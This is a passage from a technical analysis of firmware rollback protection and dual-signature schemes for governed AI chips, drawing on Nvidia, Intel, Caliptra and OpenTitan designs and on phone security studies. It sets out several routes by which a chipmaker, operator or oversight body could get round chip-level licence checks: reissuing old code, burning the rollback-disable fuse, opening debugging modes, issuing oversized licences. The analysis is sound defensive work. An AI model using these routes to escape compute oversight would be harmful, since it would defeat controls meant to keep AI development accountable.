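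In practice, Nvidia chooses the number in each signed release, and the equipment maker decides whether computers already in cars enforce it. The normal procedure never raises the floor above a number that Nvidia has signed. An equipment maker that wanted to exclude one of Nvidia's releases early would have to ask Nvidia for firmware with a higher number.

### Intel's Stratix 10: separate fuses for separate signatures

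Intel and the owner of a Stratix 10 chip have separate controls. Intel always signs the firmware, and the owner can sign other files, such as the circuit design that configures the chip for a particular job. Each party's keys have their own cancellation fuses, so the owner can cancel the key for an outdated circuit design without affecting the firmware.

Blocking old firmware requires burning a fuse that cancels one of Intel's keys. Intel addresses its instructions to the customer and describes the feature as a way "to help you control" which firmware the chip can load. Customers can use this feature without turning on any of the chip's other security features.

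Intel decides which key signs a release, but the owner seems to decide when the chip stops accepting that key. Intel might find a hole in its firmware and sign the corrected release with a new key. A cautious owner would install and test the corrected release, then blow the fuse that cancels the old key. Another owner might leave the fuse intact to keep the old release available, and the chip would then continue to accept the flawed firmware.

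The chip has fuses for two parties, but its firmware needs only Intel's signature. The owner can't use its own keys to approve or reject the firmware and can only cancel Intel's keys.

### Caliptra's two signatures

Caliptra comes closest to the dual signature an oversight body would need, because the chip's vendor and its owner both sign the same firmware. In the July 2025 specification, CHIPS Alliance (2025) names AMD, Microsoft and Nvidia as contributors. It calls Caliptra a "committed intercept" for Google's and Microsoft's own cloud chips and for AMD's server chips, meaning that these planned products will include the design.

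The statement lists Nvidia as a contributor to the specification but not among the companies planning products that use it, while Google is listed only among the companies planning products. It doesn't name individual chips, so it doesn't establish that Google's TPUs or AMD's Instinct accelerators, the two companies' main AI chips, will contain Caliptra.

The vendor's signature shows that the firmware is genuine, and the owner's lets a company such as a cloud provider restrict its chips to updates it has approved. Each party signs twice, once with a conventional method and once with a method meant to resist quantum computers, so the boot ROM checks four signatures.

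Both parties sign the header at the front of the firmware file, but not quite the same part of it. The main specification sets out the coverage as follows:

| Part of the header | Vendor's signature covers it | Owner's signature covers it |
|---|---|---|
| Security version number | Yes | Yes |
| Hash of the table of contents, which in turn covers the firmware | Yes | Yes |
| Vendor's dates for the chip's certificates | Yes | Yes |
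| Owner's dates for the chip's certificates | No | Yes |

According to the boot ROM's documentation, the security version number is in the table of contents instead of the header. CHIPS Alliance says both signatures still cover the number because they cover the table's hash. Neither party can therefore change the number after the other has signed.

### Is the owner's signature mandatory?

Every Caliptra firmware file needs an owner's signature, but the chip doesn't always require it to come from a particular owner. The file contains the owner's public key. If the chip's fuses hold a hash of an owner's key, the boot ROM compares the file's key against that hash and stops if they don't match. If those fuses are blank and the chip has no other record of its owner, the ROM checks the signature with whatever key is in the file.

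Anyone can create a key pair, put the public key in the file and sign with the private key. On a chip without a recorded owner, this signature shows only that somebody signed the file, and the vendor could supply both signatures itself. A second signer has real control only after the chip has a record of that signer's key.

The factory burns the hash of the vendor's key during manufacture, but the fuse map lists the owner's hash as one to burn in the field. Until that happens, a chip intended for two signers would in effect have only one.

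CHIPS Alliance's Caliptra provides some protection while the chip is running, because it stores the owner's key from startup and rejects a live update that uses another. It also puts the hash of the owner's key into a certificate that outsiders can check, along with a record of whether the fuses contain an owner's hash. An inspector could therefore detect a chip that accepts any owner, although the chip would still run the firmware.

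The owner also has fewer ways to cancel a key, because Caliptra has fuses for revoking individual vendor keys but not individual owner keys. An owner whose key was stolen would have to use whatever procedure the chip's designer provides for changing the owner's record. If an oversight body were the second signer, that procedure would need as much protection as the signing key, since anyone who could change the record could replace the oversight body as signer.

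### Who chooses Caliptra's security version number?

The specification doesn't assign the choice of version number to either party. Each release has a single version number, which both the vendor and the owner must sign. The vendor's signature doesn't cover the owner's dates, so the vendor can sign first and the owner can add its dates later. If the vendor does sign first, the owner must accept the vendor's number or refuse the release.

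Release 7, for example, fixes the licence check and carries the number 3, while release 6 carries a 2. An owner who wants to be able to return to release 6 would prefer release 7 to carry a 2 as well, but changing the number would invalidate the vendor's signature. The owner can refuse to sign release 7, but then its chips have to stay on release 6. An owner who wants a higher number than the vendor chose can't change it either, and refusing to sign doesn't raise the floor.

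If the vendor and the owner specify different certificate dates, however, Caliptra uses the owner's. A similar field could let a second signer request a higher floor than the first, but Caliptra's own firmware header has no such field.

These rules cover only Caliptra's own firmware. The main manifest covers the rest of the chip's firmware, and Caliptra checks that manifest with keys from its own firmware file. A licence check might well be in this other firmware. Two signers who wanted control over that firmware would have to make sure the manifest also required both signatures.

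Caliptra also has a fuse that turns off its rollback protection. CHIPS Alliance includes it for companies that prefer to manage old firmware with a separate security chip. Once someone burns this fuse, the boot ROM no longer compares the release's number with the floor. The fuses that store the floor keep their value but have no effect.

The fuse map allows this fuse to be burned either at the factory or in the field. The chip's designer has to decide who may authorise that, as with other fuses that can change after manufacture. On a chip that enforces an agreement, authority to burn it would be as important as authority to sign firmware, because burning this one fuse would let the chip again run every old release that still had valid signatures. The chip would at least report the change, because its measurements include the state of this fuse and give the floor as 0 when the protection is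 off.

### How an owner differs from an oversight body

The chip's designer signs the firmware in the car computers, the Stratix 10 and Caliptra, and the chip's buyer is the second party. Bad firmware affects the car makers and cloud companies that buy the chips, so these buyers have good commercial reason to block dangerous releases and to stay able to reinstall an earlier version if a new one is broken. CHIPS Alliance describes support for both as critical for hyperscalers, the largest cloud companies.

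The operator has the chips, and it is the party that the floor is supposed to restrain. If an oversight body took over the equipment maker's role in the DRIVE design, it could insist that the factory burn the opt-in fuse, but its share of the floor would still rise only when someone in the data center installed new firmware. The operator could postpone the update or leave an old copy in the backup. Leaving this choice to a car maker is reasonable because the car maker mainly bears the risk itself, but an operator could use it to avoid the rules.

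Owners also decide only for their own chips. A cloud company can install a release on a hundred servers, watch them for a week and then raise the floor on the rest of its servers. An oversight body's signature would apply to every chip of that model, including chips that belong to companies in rival countries. The body would have to rely on those companies for much of the testing, and some of them might prefer that the floor never rise.

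When a chip is resold, the buyer needs to replace the previous owner's key, and the Caliptra boot ROM has commands to help transfer a device to a new owner. An oversight body's key has to stay in place through every sale, or a smuggler could remove the body's control by registering as the new owner. The factory would have to burn the hash of the body's key into the chip as permanently as the vendor's, and the chip would have to exclude that key from ownership transfers.

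Caliptra also supports only two firmware signers. If an oversight body replaced the owner as a signer, cloud companies could no longer approve firmware for their own chips. Adding the body's signature to the existing two would require a third key check in the boot ROM, which a firmware update can't add to chips that have already left the factory.

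## How well has rollback protection held up in practice?

Rollback protection has mostly worked where device makers used it, but many makers rarely or never raise the minimum version. This evidence comes from phones, PCs and servers, because no AI chip that needs two signatures has a track record yet. Rollback protection has also failed because a component had no minimum version, the signature check had a flaw, or someone stole a signing key or tampered with the hardware.

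### Phone makers rarely raise the floor

The largest study covered Android phones. Their processors have a protected area for small programs called trusted applications, which check fingerprints, store keys and play copy-protected video. The phone maker or a supplier signs each program, and many phones keep a separate minimum version for each one. Someone who controls the rest of the device may want to load an old version with a known flaw, and policy code on an AI chip could face the same threat.

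*Spill the TeA* (Busch, Mao and Payer, 2024) examined whether phone makers that fixed a flaw in a trusted application also blocked the flawed version. The study covered 1,330 firmware images for 51 phone models from five makers, which together account for over 65% of the Android market. The researchers read the version number in each of the 35,541 copies of trusted applications in these images and matched the copies against 37 publicly known flaws.

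| Maker | Phone models | Floor increases | Models that still accept an application with a known flaw |
|---|---|---|---|
| Samsung | 22 | 190 | 16 |
| Xiaomi | 9 | 0 | 4 |
| Oppo | 9 | 0 | 5 |
| Vivo | 7 | 0 | 4 |
| Transsion | 4 | 0 | 0 |

Of the 35,541 copies, 2,582 had a known flaw, but only 22 applications had their version floor raised enough to block a flawed version. On their newest firmware, 29 of the 51 models would still load at least one flawed application. Transsion's count of zero does not show that its phones are safe, because the researchers had no public flaws to test for on them, and the phones use a system with no version floors. The paper reports a total of 265 flawed applications that phones would still load, but the rows of its results table add up to 307.

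The researchers then tried to load old applications on four real phones. This required control of the phone's operating system but no laboratory equipment. The old applications loaded, except for one whose minimum version Samsung had raised. On two fully updated phones, a Samsung Galaxy S10 and a Xiaomi Redmi 9A, they loaded an old application and took control of it.

When Samsung blocked a flawed version, the update came out an average of 99 days after the flaw became public. Samsung told Busch and colleagues that it protects models released after the Galaxy S22. It said it couldn't extend this protection to the older phones they had reported because the change needed a huge update that included internal infrastructure. Xiaomi, Oppo, Vivo and the chip company MediaTek had not replied when the paper came out.

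Raising the minimum version can also alert attackers to a flaw in older versions. Samsung fixed a flaw in a video application on both its A10 and S10 phones, but raised the minimum version only on the A10. Anyone who noticed the increase had a hint that the older version was worth attacking, and the S10 would still load it. An oversight body could cause the same problem by raising the minimum version on one AI chip before others that share its code.

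The problem has continued since the study. In December 2025, 0ddc0de, gannimo and Philipp presented *Not To Be Trusted* at the Chaos Communication Congress, a hacker conference in Germany. It described an attack on a fully updated Xiaomi Redmi Note 11. The phone's newest firmware contained a corrected application, but the phone still accepted the flawed version.

A maker can offer rollback protection without ever raising the minimum version its devices accept. *Empowering IoT Firmware Secure Update with Customization Rights* (2025) collected information on 200 internet-connected devices and found that commercial makers such as Cisco and TP-Link generally offer rollback protection, while open-source projects often don't. Xiaomi, Oppo and Vivo never raised a minimum version in the firmware that Busch and colleagues studied, although 21 of their phone models supported it.

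There seems to be no comparable study of AI chips, but old firmware for Nvidia's Hopper boards has known flaws. An alert from the UAE Cyber Security Council lists two that Nvidia fixed in version 1.6.0. The more serious one let an attacker with administrator access to the server's management controller take over the board's own controller.

*CVE-2025-23301* (2025), from Spain's cybersecurity institute, INCIBE, describes a later flaw that could let an attacker set an unsafe level of debugging access. Exploit Intel's *CVE-2025-23301*, an entry with a machine-written title, lists the affected Hopper versions as 1.7.1 and earlier. Nvidia doesn't support downgrading from 1.8.0 to those versions. It may have raised a minimum version to block this flaw, but the match could also be a coincidence.

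### Components without a floor

Xiaomi's flawed applications stayed usable partly because BeanPod, the system that runs them on Xiaomi's MediaTek phones, has no version counter for blocking an old application once Xiaomi publishes a corrected one. The Redmi 9A even loaded an application that came from another phone's firmware and had never been part of the Redmi 9A's own.

Removing a component from new firmware doesn't solve this either. Samsung dropped two applications from the Galaxy S21 after its first firmware release but never raised their minimum versions, so the phone would still load them. On an AI chip, the signers would need to block old copies of components they no longer use.

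Google chose a simpler design for its Pixel 6 and later phones, which load trusted applications only as part of the signed firmware. In exchange, Google gave up support for other companies' trusted applications. Putting policy code in an AI chip's main firmware would have a similar advantage, because the main firmware's minimum version would also cover the policy code.

Graphics processors can also have gaps in rollback protection. *FAARM* (2025) proposes a defence for Arm's Mali graphics processors against an earlier attack called Mole, which could load both altered and outdated firmware. The defence adds a signature check and a version counter, and slows loading by less than 2%. The tests used synthetic firmware, not products in use.

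Nvidia's data center GPUs have several processors with their own firmware. *Blueprint, Bootstrap, and Bridge* (2025) cites an Nvidia engineer who says startup begins with a Microchip controller outside the GPU, if the card has one, and continues through three processors inside the GPU. The external controller and a boot ROM inside the GPU both authenticate the first internal processor's firmware, so fooling the external controller alone would not be enough to load unsigned code on that processor.

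Firmware for the next processor usually comes with Nvidia's driver, and the paper describes the exact sequence after that as opaque. If the licence check were in firmware that comes with the driver, a minimum version for the GPU's startup firmware might not stop an operator from loading an old version of the check.

### Flaws in the signature check

In February 2025, AMD disclosed a flaw, found by Google researchers, that could let its EPYC server processors accept forged microcode, the code inside a processor that helps control how it carries out instructions. An attacker needed administrator access to the server but not physical access. According to Supermicro's *AMD Security Bulletin AMD-SB-7033, March 2025* (2025), the attacker could change how the processor executes instructions and expose protected data.

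According to MiTAC Computing's *AMD CPU Microcode Signature Verification Vulnerability* (2025), the Google researchers could forge a signature for any microcode. AMD had received no reports of anyone using the attack. A minimum version does not protect against this kind of flaw, because the attacker can give the forged release a high version number.

AMD began sending fixes to server makers in December 2024, before disclosing the flaw. But Ubuntu's *EntrySign* (2026) warns that a complete fix requires new startup firmware from each server's manufacturer. The flaw affects five generations of processor designs, so many manufacturers and owners have to act. A server without the fix can't load AMD's newest microcode, so updated versions of Linux load the last compatible release, from October 2025.

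Linux developers also added a list of checksums for AMD's genuine microcode, and Linux won't load any microcode that isn't on the list. This check doesn't depend on AMD's signature method. It helps an owner whose server has an intruder, but an operator who wants to load forged microcode could install a version of Linux without the list.

Caliptra has had flaws in its checks too. *Mjolnir* (MacDonald, Lundin and colleagues, 2026) lists five that received public security advisories in 2026. One, rated high severity, let an attacker bypass authentication of a firmware update. Another could let an attacker bypass secure boot. The files it affects include boot ROM code, so chips made with that code would keep the flaw permanently.

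The same researchers used AI agents to search Caliptra and two other open-source security designs. The projects' maintainers confirmed 64 reports of previously unknown security bugs, though some reports may describe the same bug. Some of the confirmed bugs are missing precautions that an attacker could exploit only with a further ability, such as physical access. The researchers didn't attack any deployed hardware.

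A search of Caliptra's main running firmware cost between about $8 and $180, depending on the AI model. An oversight body could easily afford many such searches before signing a release. A state trying to evade the rules could run them too, at least on firmware with public source code, and it would have years to search the releases that chips still accept.

### Stolen signing keys

In 2023, attackers published files stolen from the PC maker MSI, including private keys for signing its firmware. MSI told customers to download firmware only from its official website. That advice can help PC owners avoid malicious firmware, but it would not stop an AI chip's operator from deliberately installing firmware signed with a stolen key.

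Raising the version floor wouldn't stop that operator either, so the signers would have to cancel the stolen key. Busch and colleagues found new signatures on only eight of the 35,541 application copies in their study, which suggests that phone makers rarely change keys to block old software.

### Attacks with physical access

Someone with physical access to the device can attack the signature check. *Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* warns that physical interference during startup can make a chip without suitable protection accept unsigned firmware. Other attacks instead target the memory that stores the minimum version.

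In *Hello Again*, Werling, Prein and colleagues (2026) attacked counters of this second sort in ordinary laptops. These counters are in a storage chip outside the processor and protect the record of how many wrong PINs someone has entered. The researchers needed physical access and low-cost hardware attached inside the laptop to restore an old record after every few guesses, so the laptop never locked them out for long.

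This method would cut the time needed to try every four-digit Windows PIN from 69 days to 40 hours. For the six-digit PIN that protects an encrypted disk, it would cut the worst case from 19 years to 20 days. One attack used a flaw in how AMD processors handle the counters, and the other used a weakness in Winbond storage chips.

None of the companies has committed to fixing the underlying flaws. AMD acknowledged the report, and Winbond said it was evaluating the problem and might revise its chip. Microsoft rated the Windows attack as moderate and agreed to raise its recommended minimum PIN length from four digits to six, which would lengthen the attack from 40 hours to 168 days.

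The counters did stop a simpler attack, in which Werling and colleagues restored an old copy of a machine's storage without interfering with the counters. Every laptop they tested that had counters rejected the old copy. Two AMD desktops without such counters accepted it.

The researchers found no product that uses these counters to block old firmware, so their results don't show that a version floor in eFuses would fail. The results do confirm that a counter outside the processor is a poor defence against the machine's owner.

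### What a second signature would have changed

A dual signature would have helped most with the stolen keys, because a thief with MSI's keys would have needed the oversight body's key as well. This assumes that one break-in couldn't reach both signers' keys.

A second signature would have helped against the forged AMD microcode only if the processor had checked it with a different method. If the processor had used the same flawed method for both signatures, an attacker could have forged both. An oversight body might still have prevented the problem by having independent experts examine the design before AMD made the chips.

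An oversight body could also put pressure on a chipmaker that never raises its minimum versions by refusing to sign a corrected release unless it carried a higher security version number. But the body would have to know that the release fixed a serious flaw. Busch and colleagues found that makers sometimes fixed such flaws without announcing them, so the body would need to see the chipmaker's internal bug reports or examine the code.

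Refusing to sign also has a downside, because chips would keep running the flawed firmware while the two signers argued. Adding signers could easily make delays longer than the 99 days in the phone study.

Two signatures would not have stopped the laptop attacks, which changed the processor's record of its own history without forging a signature. They also wouldn't protect a component that the chip loads without checking. Fixing both problems requires better hardware, which the signers would have to insist on before the chips are manufactured.

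### How far the comparison with AI chips holds

In some ways, AI chips should be easier to protect than phones. A phone maker must support dozens of models with software from several suppliers, while a few companies design most advanced AI chips. An oversight body would also have a strong reason to make sure that the minimum version is raised after each serious flaw, whereas few phone buyers would notice whether it was.

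AI chips would face a much more dangerous attacker than phones do, though. A phone's owner usually wants its protections to work, and a thief has one phone and limited time. A state that wanted to escape an agreement would own the AI chips, control the buildings and employ the administrators. AMD's bulletin treats administrator access as something an attacker has to gain, but the operator of an AI data center already has it.

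Public research is probably a poor guide to what states can do. Werling and colleagues worked at a university with cheap equipment, and a state could spend far more and keep its methods secret. O'Gara, Kulp and colleagues therefore argue in *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* (2025) that AI chips may need tamper protection that can resist state-level attackers. Published research also overrepresents failures of protection, because a team that finds no flaw in a device has less to report.

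The number of chips that would need modifying offers some protection against physical attacks. O'Gara and colleagues note that leading AI developers typically use more than 100,000 advanced chips to train a system. If each chip took an hour to modify, one technician would need about 50 years of full-time work to modify 100,000. A state could hire enough technicians to finish in a few months, but it would also have to hide the work from inspectors. An administrator could exploit a flaw like AMD's on every affected chip using software alone.

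## Could a chipmaker roll chips back alone?

A chipmaker can roll chips back alone if the boot ROM checks only its signature, however high the version floor is. If the boot ROM also requires the oversight body's signature, the chipmaker can't bring back firmware from before the agreement. Chips would still run releases 5 and 6, which have a flawed licence check, until the floor rises past them. The chipmaker would also keep other powers, such as control of the debugging keys, that could help it get round the rules.

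"Alone" here means without the oversight body's agreement. The operator normally installs the firmware, but an operator who routinely installs the newest release may not know what is in it. A chipmaker that can put old code into a new release therefore doesn't need the operator's knowing help, whereas going back to an old release requires an operator to do so deliberately.

### If the chip checks only the chipmaker's signature

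Suppose a chip has a floor of 3 and checks only the chipmaker's signature. It rejects release 4, whose security version number is 1. The chipmaker can still get release 4's code onto the chip by changing that number to 4, signing the new file and publishing it as release 9. Operators install release 9 like any other update. The boot ROM accepts it because the signature is valid and 4 is above the floor, and the chip then runs firmware that has no licence check.

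The version floor is still working as designed. It blocks people who have copies of old releases but can't sign new ones. The chipmaker can get past it because the floor compares two version numbers, and the chipmaker chose one of them.

The reissue could also be hard to undo. Caliptra raises the main firmware's floor to each release's number. On a chip that does this, release 9 would raise the floor to 4, and the chip would then reject releases 7 and 8, which carry the number 3. Restoring the licence check would take a new release carrying the number 4 or higher, which only the chipmaker could sign.

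Petrie's licensing design has this weakness. The chip checks licences with the regulator's public key, but Petrie explains that this key is inside the firmware file, where only the chipmaker's signature protects it. The chipmaker could publish firmware that contains a different public key and then issue licences itself.

Petrie suggests that each licence could need signatures from several regulators, perhaps two-thirds of an approved group, in case someone steals one regulator's key. That wouldn't restrain the chipmaker, which could replace all the regulators' public keys at once. Petrie also thinks chipmakers probably shouldn't decide who gets a licence, because they might approve doubtful requests to avoid bad publicity. If the chipmaker alone signs the firmware, it can take back the power to decide whenever it likes.

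This may be acceptable for export controls, which Petrie had in mind, because a government can fine or prosecute a chipmaker in its jurisdiction. In an international agreement, the other states would lack that power over the chipmaker, and they would also have to trust the chipmaker's government not to order a reissue.

A secretly signed update would also be hard to rule out. *Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* points out that proving someone signed an update is trivial, because the signature is the proof. Proving that they didn't sign one would probably require hardware evidence from every device that holds the private key.

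### Chips that are already in data centers

A boot ROM that checks one signature will always check only one, so an agreement that covers existing chips has to work around this.

Some chips, such as Caliptra chips with no recorded owner, might have a second check that nobody has switched on yet. If the signers burned the hash of the oversight body's key into a Caliptra chip's fuses, the ROM would from then on reject releases 1 to 4, because the body never signed them. This would work only on chips whose owner fuses are still blank and unlocked.

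On other chips, the two parties could share control of a single signing key. The OpenTitan project, which develops an open-source design for security chips, suggests that a chip's owner could keep its most valuable key offline in a hardware security module (a device that stores keys and signs with them) and require several people to approve each use. A chipmaker and an oversight body could similarly keep the firmware key in such a module and require both parties to approve each use. The chip would then check a single signature that both had approved.

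Before the agreement, only the chipmaker held its keys, and it may have kept copies. The parties would therefore need to switch to a spare key that the chips already recognise, and cancel all the others on every chip. The oversight body would still have to trust the chipmaker's assurance that no copy of the spare key exists. This arrangement is clearly weaker than requiring a second signature, though it may be the best option for chips already in service.

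### If the boot ROM checks both signatures

A new chip leaves the factory with the hashes of both parties' keys burned in. If the chipmaker reissues release 4 as release 9, the boot ROM rejects it because it lacks the oversight body's signature. The chipmaker can't copy that signature from release 5, because it matches only release 5's contents. The ROM also rejects the original release 4, even on a chip with a floor of zero.

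Releases 5 and 6 are different because the oversight body signed them and can't take its signature back. They carry the number 2, so they will start on any chip with a floor of 2 or lower. The chipmaker wouldn't have to sign anything new. It could give an operator a copy of release 6, or the operator might have kept one. The table shows which releases would run in each case.

| Signatures the boot ROM checks | Floor | Releases that run | Release 4 reissued with the number 4 |
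|---|---|---|---|
| Chipmaker's only | 1 | 1 to 8 | Runs |
| Chipmaker's only | 3 | 7 and 8 | Runs |
| Both | 1 | 5 to 8 | Chip refuses it |
| Both | 3 | 7 and 8 | Chip refuses it |

The second signature keeps out code that the oversight body never approved, but not code that it approved and later regretted. The minimum version blocks that older code. *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* warns that owners might report installing the latest update and then secretly return to the old rules. The second signature would not prevent this if the oversight body had signed the old rules too.

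The oversight body also has to know what it is signing. A chipmaker could put release 6's flaw back into release 9 and submit it as a routine fix. If the body has the source code, it can compare release 9 with release 8 line by line, then build the file from that source to confirm that it matches the one submitted. If it receives only the finished file, it is mostly relying on the chipmaker's account of what has changed.

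### Why the boot ROM has to check the second signature

A chip can check two parties' signatures without its boot ROM checking both. OpenTitan divides the work between the silicon creator, which makes the chip, and the silicon owner:

1. The boot ROM checks the creator's signature on the next stage, called ROM_EXT.
2. ROM_EXT checks the signature on the bootloader, in much the same way as the ROM checked ROM_EXT, according to documentation from OpenSecura, another open-source hardware project.
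3. The bootloader starts the rest of the owner's software. OpenTitan's *Ownership Transfer* specifies that the owner signs both the bootloader and the kernel, the core of the operating system.

OpenTitan aims to let owners transfer chips without help or interference from the chipmaker. But the check on the owner's signature is in ROM_EXT, which the chipmaker can replace. The chipmaker could sign a new ROM_EXT that skips the check or accepts somebody else's key. A company that buys security chips may be happy to trust the chipmaker that far, but an oversight body would be relying on the chipmaker not to remove the body's own veto.

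The same thing could happen in the running example. Suppose the boot ROM checks only the chipmaker's signature, and release 5 makes the chip install only updates with both signatures. Someone writes release 4 to the chip's storage, bypassing the installer. At the next start, the ROM finds a valid signature from the chipmaker and runs release 4. Release 4 has no licence check and doesn't require a second signature, so the chip will install anything the chipmaker signs. A floor of 2 would block release 4, but the chipmaker could reissue it with a higher number.

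An advantage of checking approvals in updatable firmware is that the parties can change the rules later. *Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* describes a design in which an update can change who approves future updates and how many signatures they need. States could then join or leave an agreement without anyone replacing the chips. But each old release contains the approval rule that applied when it was issued. If release 5 needed the chipmaker and one state, and release 7 needs the chipmaker and five states, a chip that goes back to release 5 also goes back to the looser rule. The signers would therefore have to raise the minimum version every time they tightened the rule.

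That design could also let a smaller majority approve changes to a parameter file, as long as the values stay within a set range. The file might set the largest licence a chip will accept. The smaller majority could then restore an old, higher limit without changing the firmware, so the parameter file would need its own minimum version.

A check in the boot ROM avoids these problems but is permanent. If the oversight body dissolved, or its members could no longer agree, nobody could update the chips again. As a compromise, the ROM could check a single key belonging to the body, so that the body could change its membership and voting rules without changing the chip.

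Caliptra uses both its boot ROM and updatable firmware for these checks. The ROM checks both parties' signatures on Caliptra's own firmware, which then checks the main manifest covering the rest of the chip's firmware. The chipmaker alone can't replace Caliptra's firmware, because both parties have to sign it. An updatable check seems acceptable if both parties must sign it and the minimum version excludes any earlier version with a weaker check.

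### What the chipmaker still controls

The chipmaker designs the chip, runs or hires the factory, and writes most of the firmware. Each of these roles gives it a possible way to bypass the oversight body, even with both checks in the boot ROM.

**Firmware that only the chipmaker signs.** *Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* cites a report that Nvidia puts 10 to 40 processor cores of one type on each GPU. Some of them run a system processor that can access everything on the GPU, including the memory controllers. If the chipmaker alone signed that processor's firmware, it could publish a version that overwrites the licence meter. The policy code would then no longer control anything, even though it would still be current and have both signatures.

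Other companies make some of the parts on an AI accelerator board and may sign those parts' firmware. Both signers should therefore have to approve the firmware of every component that can read or change the policy code's memory, and each of these components needs a minimum firmware version. Designing the hardware so that few components have this access would be better still, because the oversight body has to review the firmware of each one that does.

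**Debugging and repair.** Chips have modes that let engineers inspect the internals of faulty ones. A Caliptra chip in normal use allows this access only to someone who proves that they hold a debugging key. The chip sends a random number and its own identifier, and the engineer has to return both with valid signatures, so an approval for one chip doesn't work on another. A chipmaker with the debugging keys therefore couldn't unlock all the chips in a data center by publishing one file, and it would need help from whoever has the chips.

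When debugging opens, Caliptra also clears its secrets and switches to a well-known test identity, so the chip can't pass as a normal one in attestation. The chip might still be able to compute, though. On a governed AI chip, both signers should have to approve debugging, and the main computing circuits should stay off while debugging is open.

CHIPS Alliance's *Caliptra Subsystem Provisioning Guide* describes life stages, recorded in fuses, that a chip can only move through in one direction. A chip in the repair stage has nearly everything open to debugging and can never return to normal use. The signers can treat such a chip as retired if somebody checks that it has left the data center.

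Burning Caliptra's disable fuse turns off rollback checks, so the chip ignores its minimum version. On a chip that needs both signatures, this would let it run releases 5 and 6 again, but not releases 1 to 4. CHIPS Alliance says that factories must never burn this fuse on production chips, and recommends that the boot ROM enforce this by checking the chip's life stage. Because the check is only a recommendation to chip designers, an oversight body would want to confirm that the ROM's code includes it.

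The main specification allows someone to burn the fuse after the chip is sold, but the provisioning guide lists it as a factory setting. The guide puts it in the same group of fuses as the debugging keys and tells factories to lock that group before the chip leaves. If the factory does this, nobody can burn the fuse later, but CHIPS Alliance doesn't require companies to follow the guide. A governed chip should either lack this fuse or leave the factory with it unburned and locked.

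Caliptra doesn't enforce its minimum versions for components when a release has no component manifest. The chipmaker can't delete the manifest from a release without invalidating both signatures, but an older release may never have had one.

Suppose the licence check is in a separate component. Release 7 adds a component manifest that raises that component's minimum version, but the signers leave the main number at 2, as in release 6. Release 6 has no component manifest, so it passes the main check and the chip never checks the component's minimum version. An operator can then go back to release 6 and its flawed licence check. To prevent this, the boot ROM should treat a missing manifest as an error. On chips that can't do so, the signers should raise the main number when they introduce the manifest.

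A floor of 3 on the chips in one data center does not affect chips made later. The provisioning guide lists version floors among the fuses to burn in the field, so a new Caliptra chip could arrive with a floor of zero. It would then run release 5 or 6 until someone started release 7 on it. The factory should therefore raise the floor before sale, as Petrie proposes. An oversight body could enforce this by refusing to license a new chip until it has seen evidence of the chip's floor.

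The factory also decides whose key the chip accepts for the second signature. If it burned in the hash of a key the chipmaker had made for itself, the chipmaker could produce both signatures. The provisioning guide makes the owner's key hash a factory setting, so the oversight body should check the hash on a sample of finished chips. The guide's fuse map, unlike the main specification's, also has fuses for cancelling an owner's keys. An oversight body in the owner's role could use these to retire a stolen key.

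Chipmakers can also influence who later becomes the second signer. In OpenTitan's scheme, either the creator or the current owner endorses a new owner's keys. If an OpenTitan chip ends up with no owner, only the creator's side can recover it. On a governed chip, the chipmaker shouldn't be able to appoint a replacement for the oversight body in either situation.

A dishonest chipmaker might divert blank chips that the factory hasn't set up yet, or build a batch with the wrong boot ROM. Caliptra's boot ROM doesn't enforce the vendor's key hash or the minimum firmware version on a blank chip. CHIPS Alliance publishes a test version of the ROM that can skip the firmware's signature checks to save time in simulations. To catch this, inspectors would have to count the chips that leave the factory and compare the ROM in some of them with the agreed code. The comparison is easier if the code is public,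 as Caliptra's is.

Firmware that only the chipmaker signs is the most worrying item here, because the chipmaker could free every chip of a given model with one ordinary update. Most of the others require either a willing operator or a decision at the factory, where inspectors might notice. An oversight body with limited time should therefore probably start by listing all of the chip's firmware components and finding out who signs each one.

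### Could the oversight body do it?

The oversight body can't reissue old code alone either, because the boot ROM would reject a release without the chipmaker's signature. Like the chipmaker, it could give an operator a copy of release 6, which would work until the floor reached 3. An official whose government wanted its own chips free of the rules might do this secretly.

If the body also signed the licences, it wouldn't need old firmware, because it could give a favoured operator a licence too large to run out. A licence for 10^18 cycles, a thousand times the allowance in Petrie's sample, would last more than 18 years, though in Petrie's design the chip loses any unused allowance when it powers off. The chip would still pass every inspection of its firmware and floor.

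Petrie doesn't say how large an allowance the chip should accept, so the policy code should set a maximum, which the body couldn't change without the chipmaker's signature. Having several regulators sign each licence, as Petrie suggests, would also prevent one member state from issuing an oversized licence by itself.

The body would have much more power on a chip organised like OpenTitan, where the owner's configuration can reset the minimum security version of the owner's bootloader. This is useful when an owner's update has failed. But if the body had the owner's role and the licence check was in the owner's software, the body could lower that minimum and load old policy code without asking the chipmaker. The chipmaker could also replace ROM_EXT without asking the body. Both parties should have to sign the same firmware, because if each signs only its own layer, each can change that layer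 without the other's consent.

The table applies the same test to both parties. "Yes" means the party could use an ordinary update to make chips run firmware with a missing or flawed licence check. "With the operator's help" means an operator would have to deliberately go back to an old release or open a debugging mode. The floor is 3 unless the table gives another value.

| Condition | Chipmaker | Oversight body |
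|---|---|---|
| The chip checks only the chipmaker's signature | Yes | No |
| The boot ROM checks the chipmaker's signature, and firmware that only the chipmaker signs checks the body's | Yes | No |
| Each party signs its own layer, and the body can reset the floor for its layer | Yes | Yes |
| The boot ROM checks both signatures, but the floor is 2 or lower | With the operator's help | With the operator's help |
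| The boot ROM checks both signatures on all firmware that could affect the licence check, and the other gaps are closed | No | No |
| Same, but the chipmaker alone signs a component that can interfere with the licence check | Yes | No |
| Same, but the chipmaker alone can approve debugging | With the operator's help | No |
| Same, but someone has burned the fuse that turns off rollback checks | With the operator's help | With the operator's help |
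| Same, but the licence check relies on a component floor that an older release without a manifest can avoid | With the operator's help | With the operator's help |

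## Which signer should set the version floor?

Neither signer should have unlimited control over the version floor, because a signer who can block a flawed release can also stop every chip. It is probably safest to let either signer raise the floor, but never above the release that a chip is already running.

A signer that can keep the floor low can keep old releases usable, such as releases 5 and 6 with their flawed licence check, while a signer that can raise it can stop chips from starting. The boot ROM makes the same comparison whether the floor was raised to block a flaw or to shut down a rival's data centers.

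In this section's examples, each release's security version number equals its release number, so a floor of 7 admits only releases 7 and 8. The boot ROM checks both signatures, so releases 1 to 4 never start.

### One disagreement under five rules

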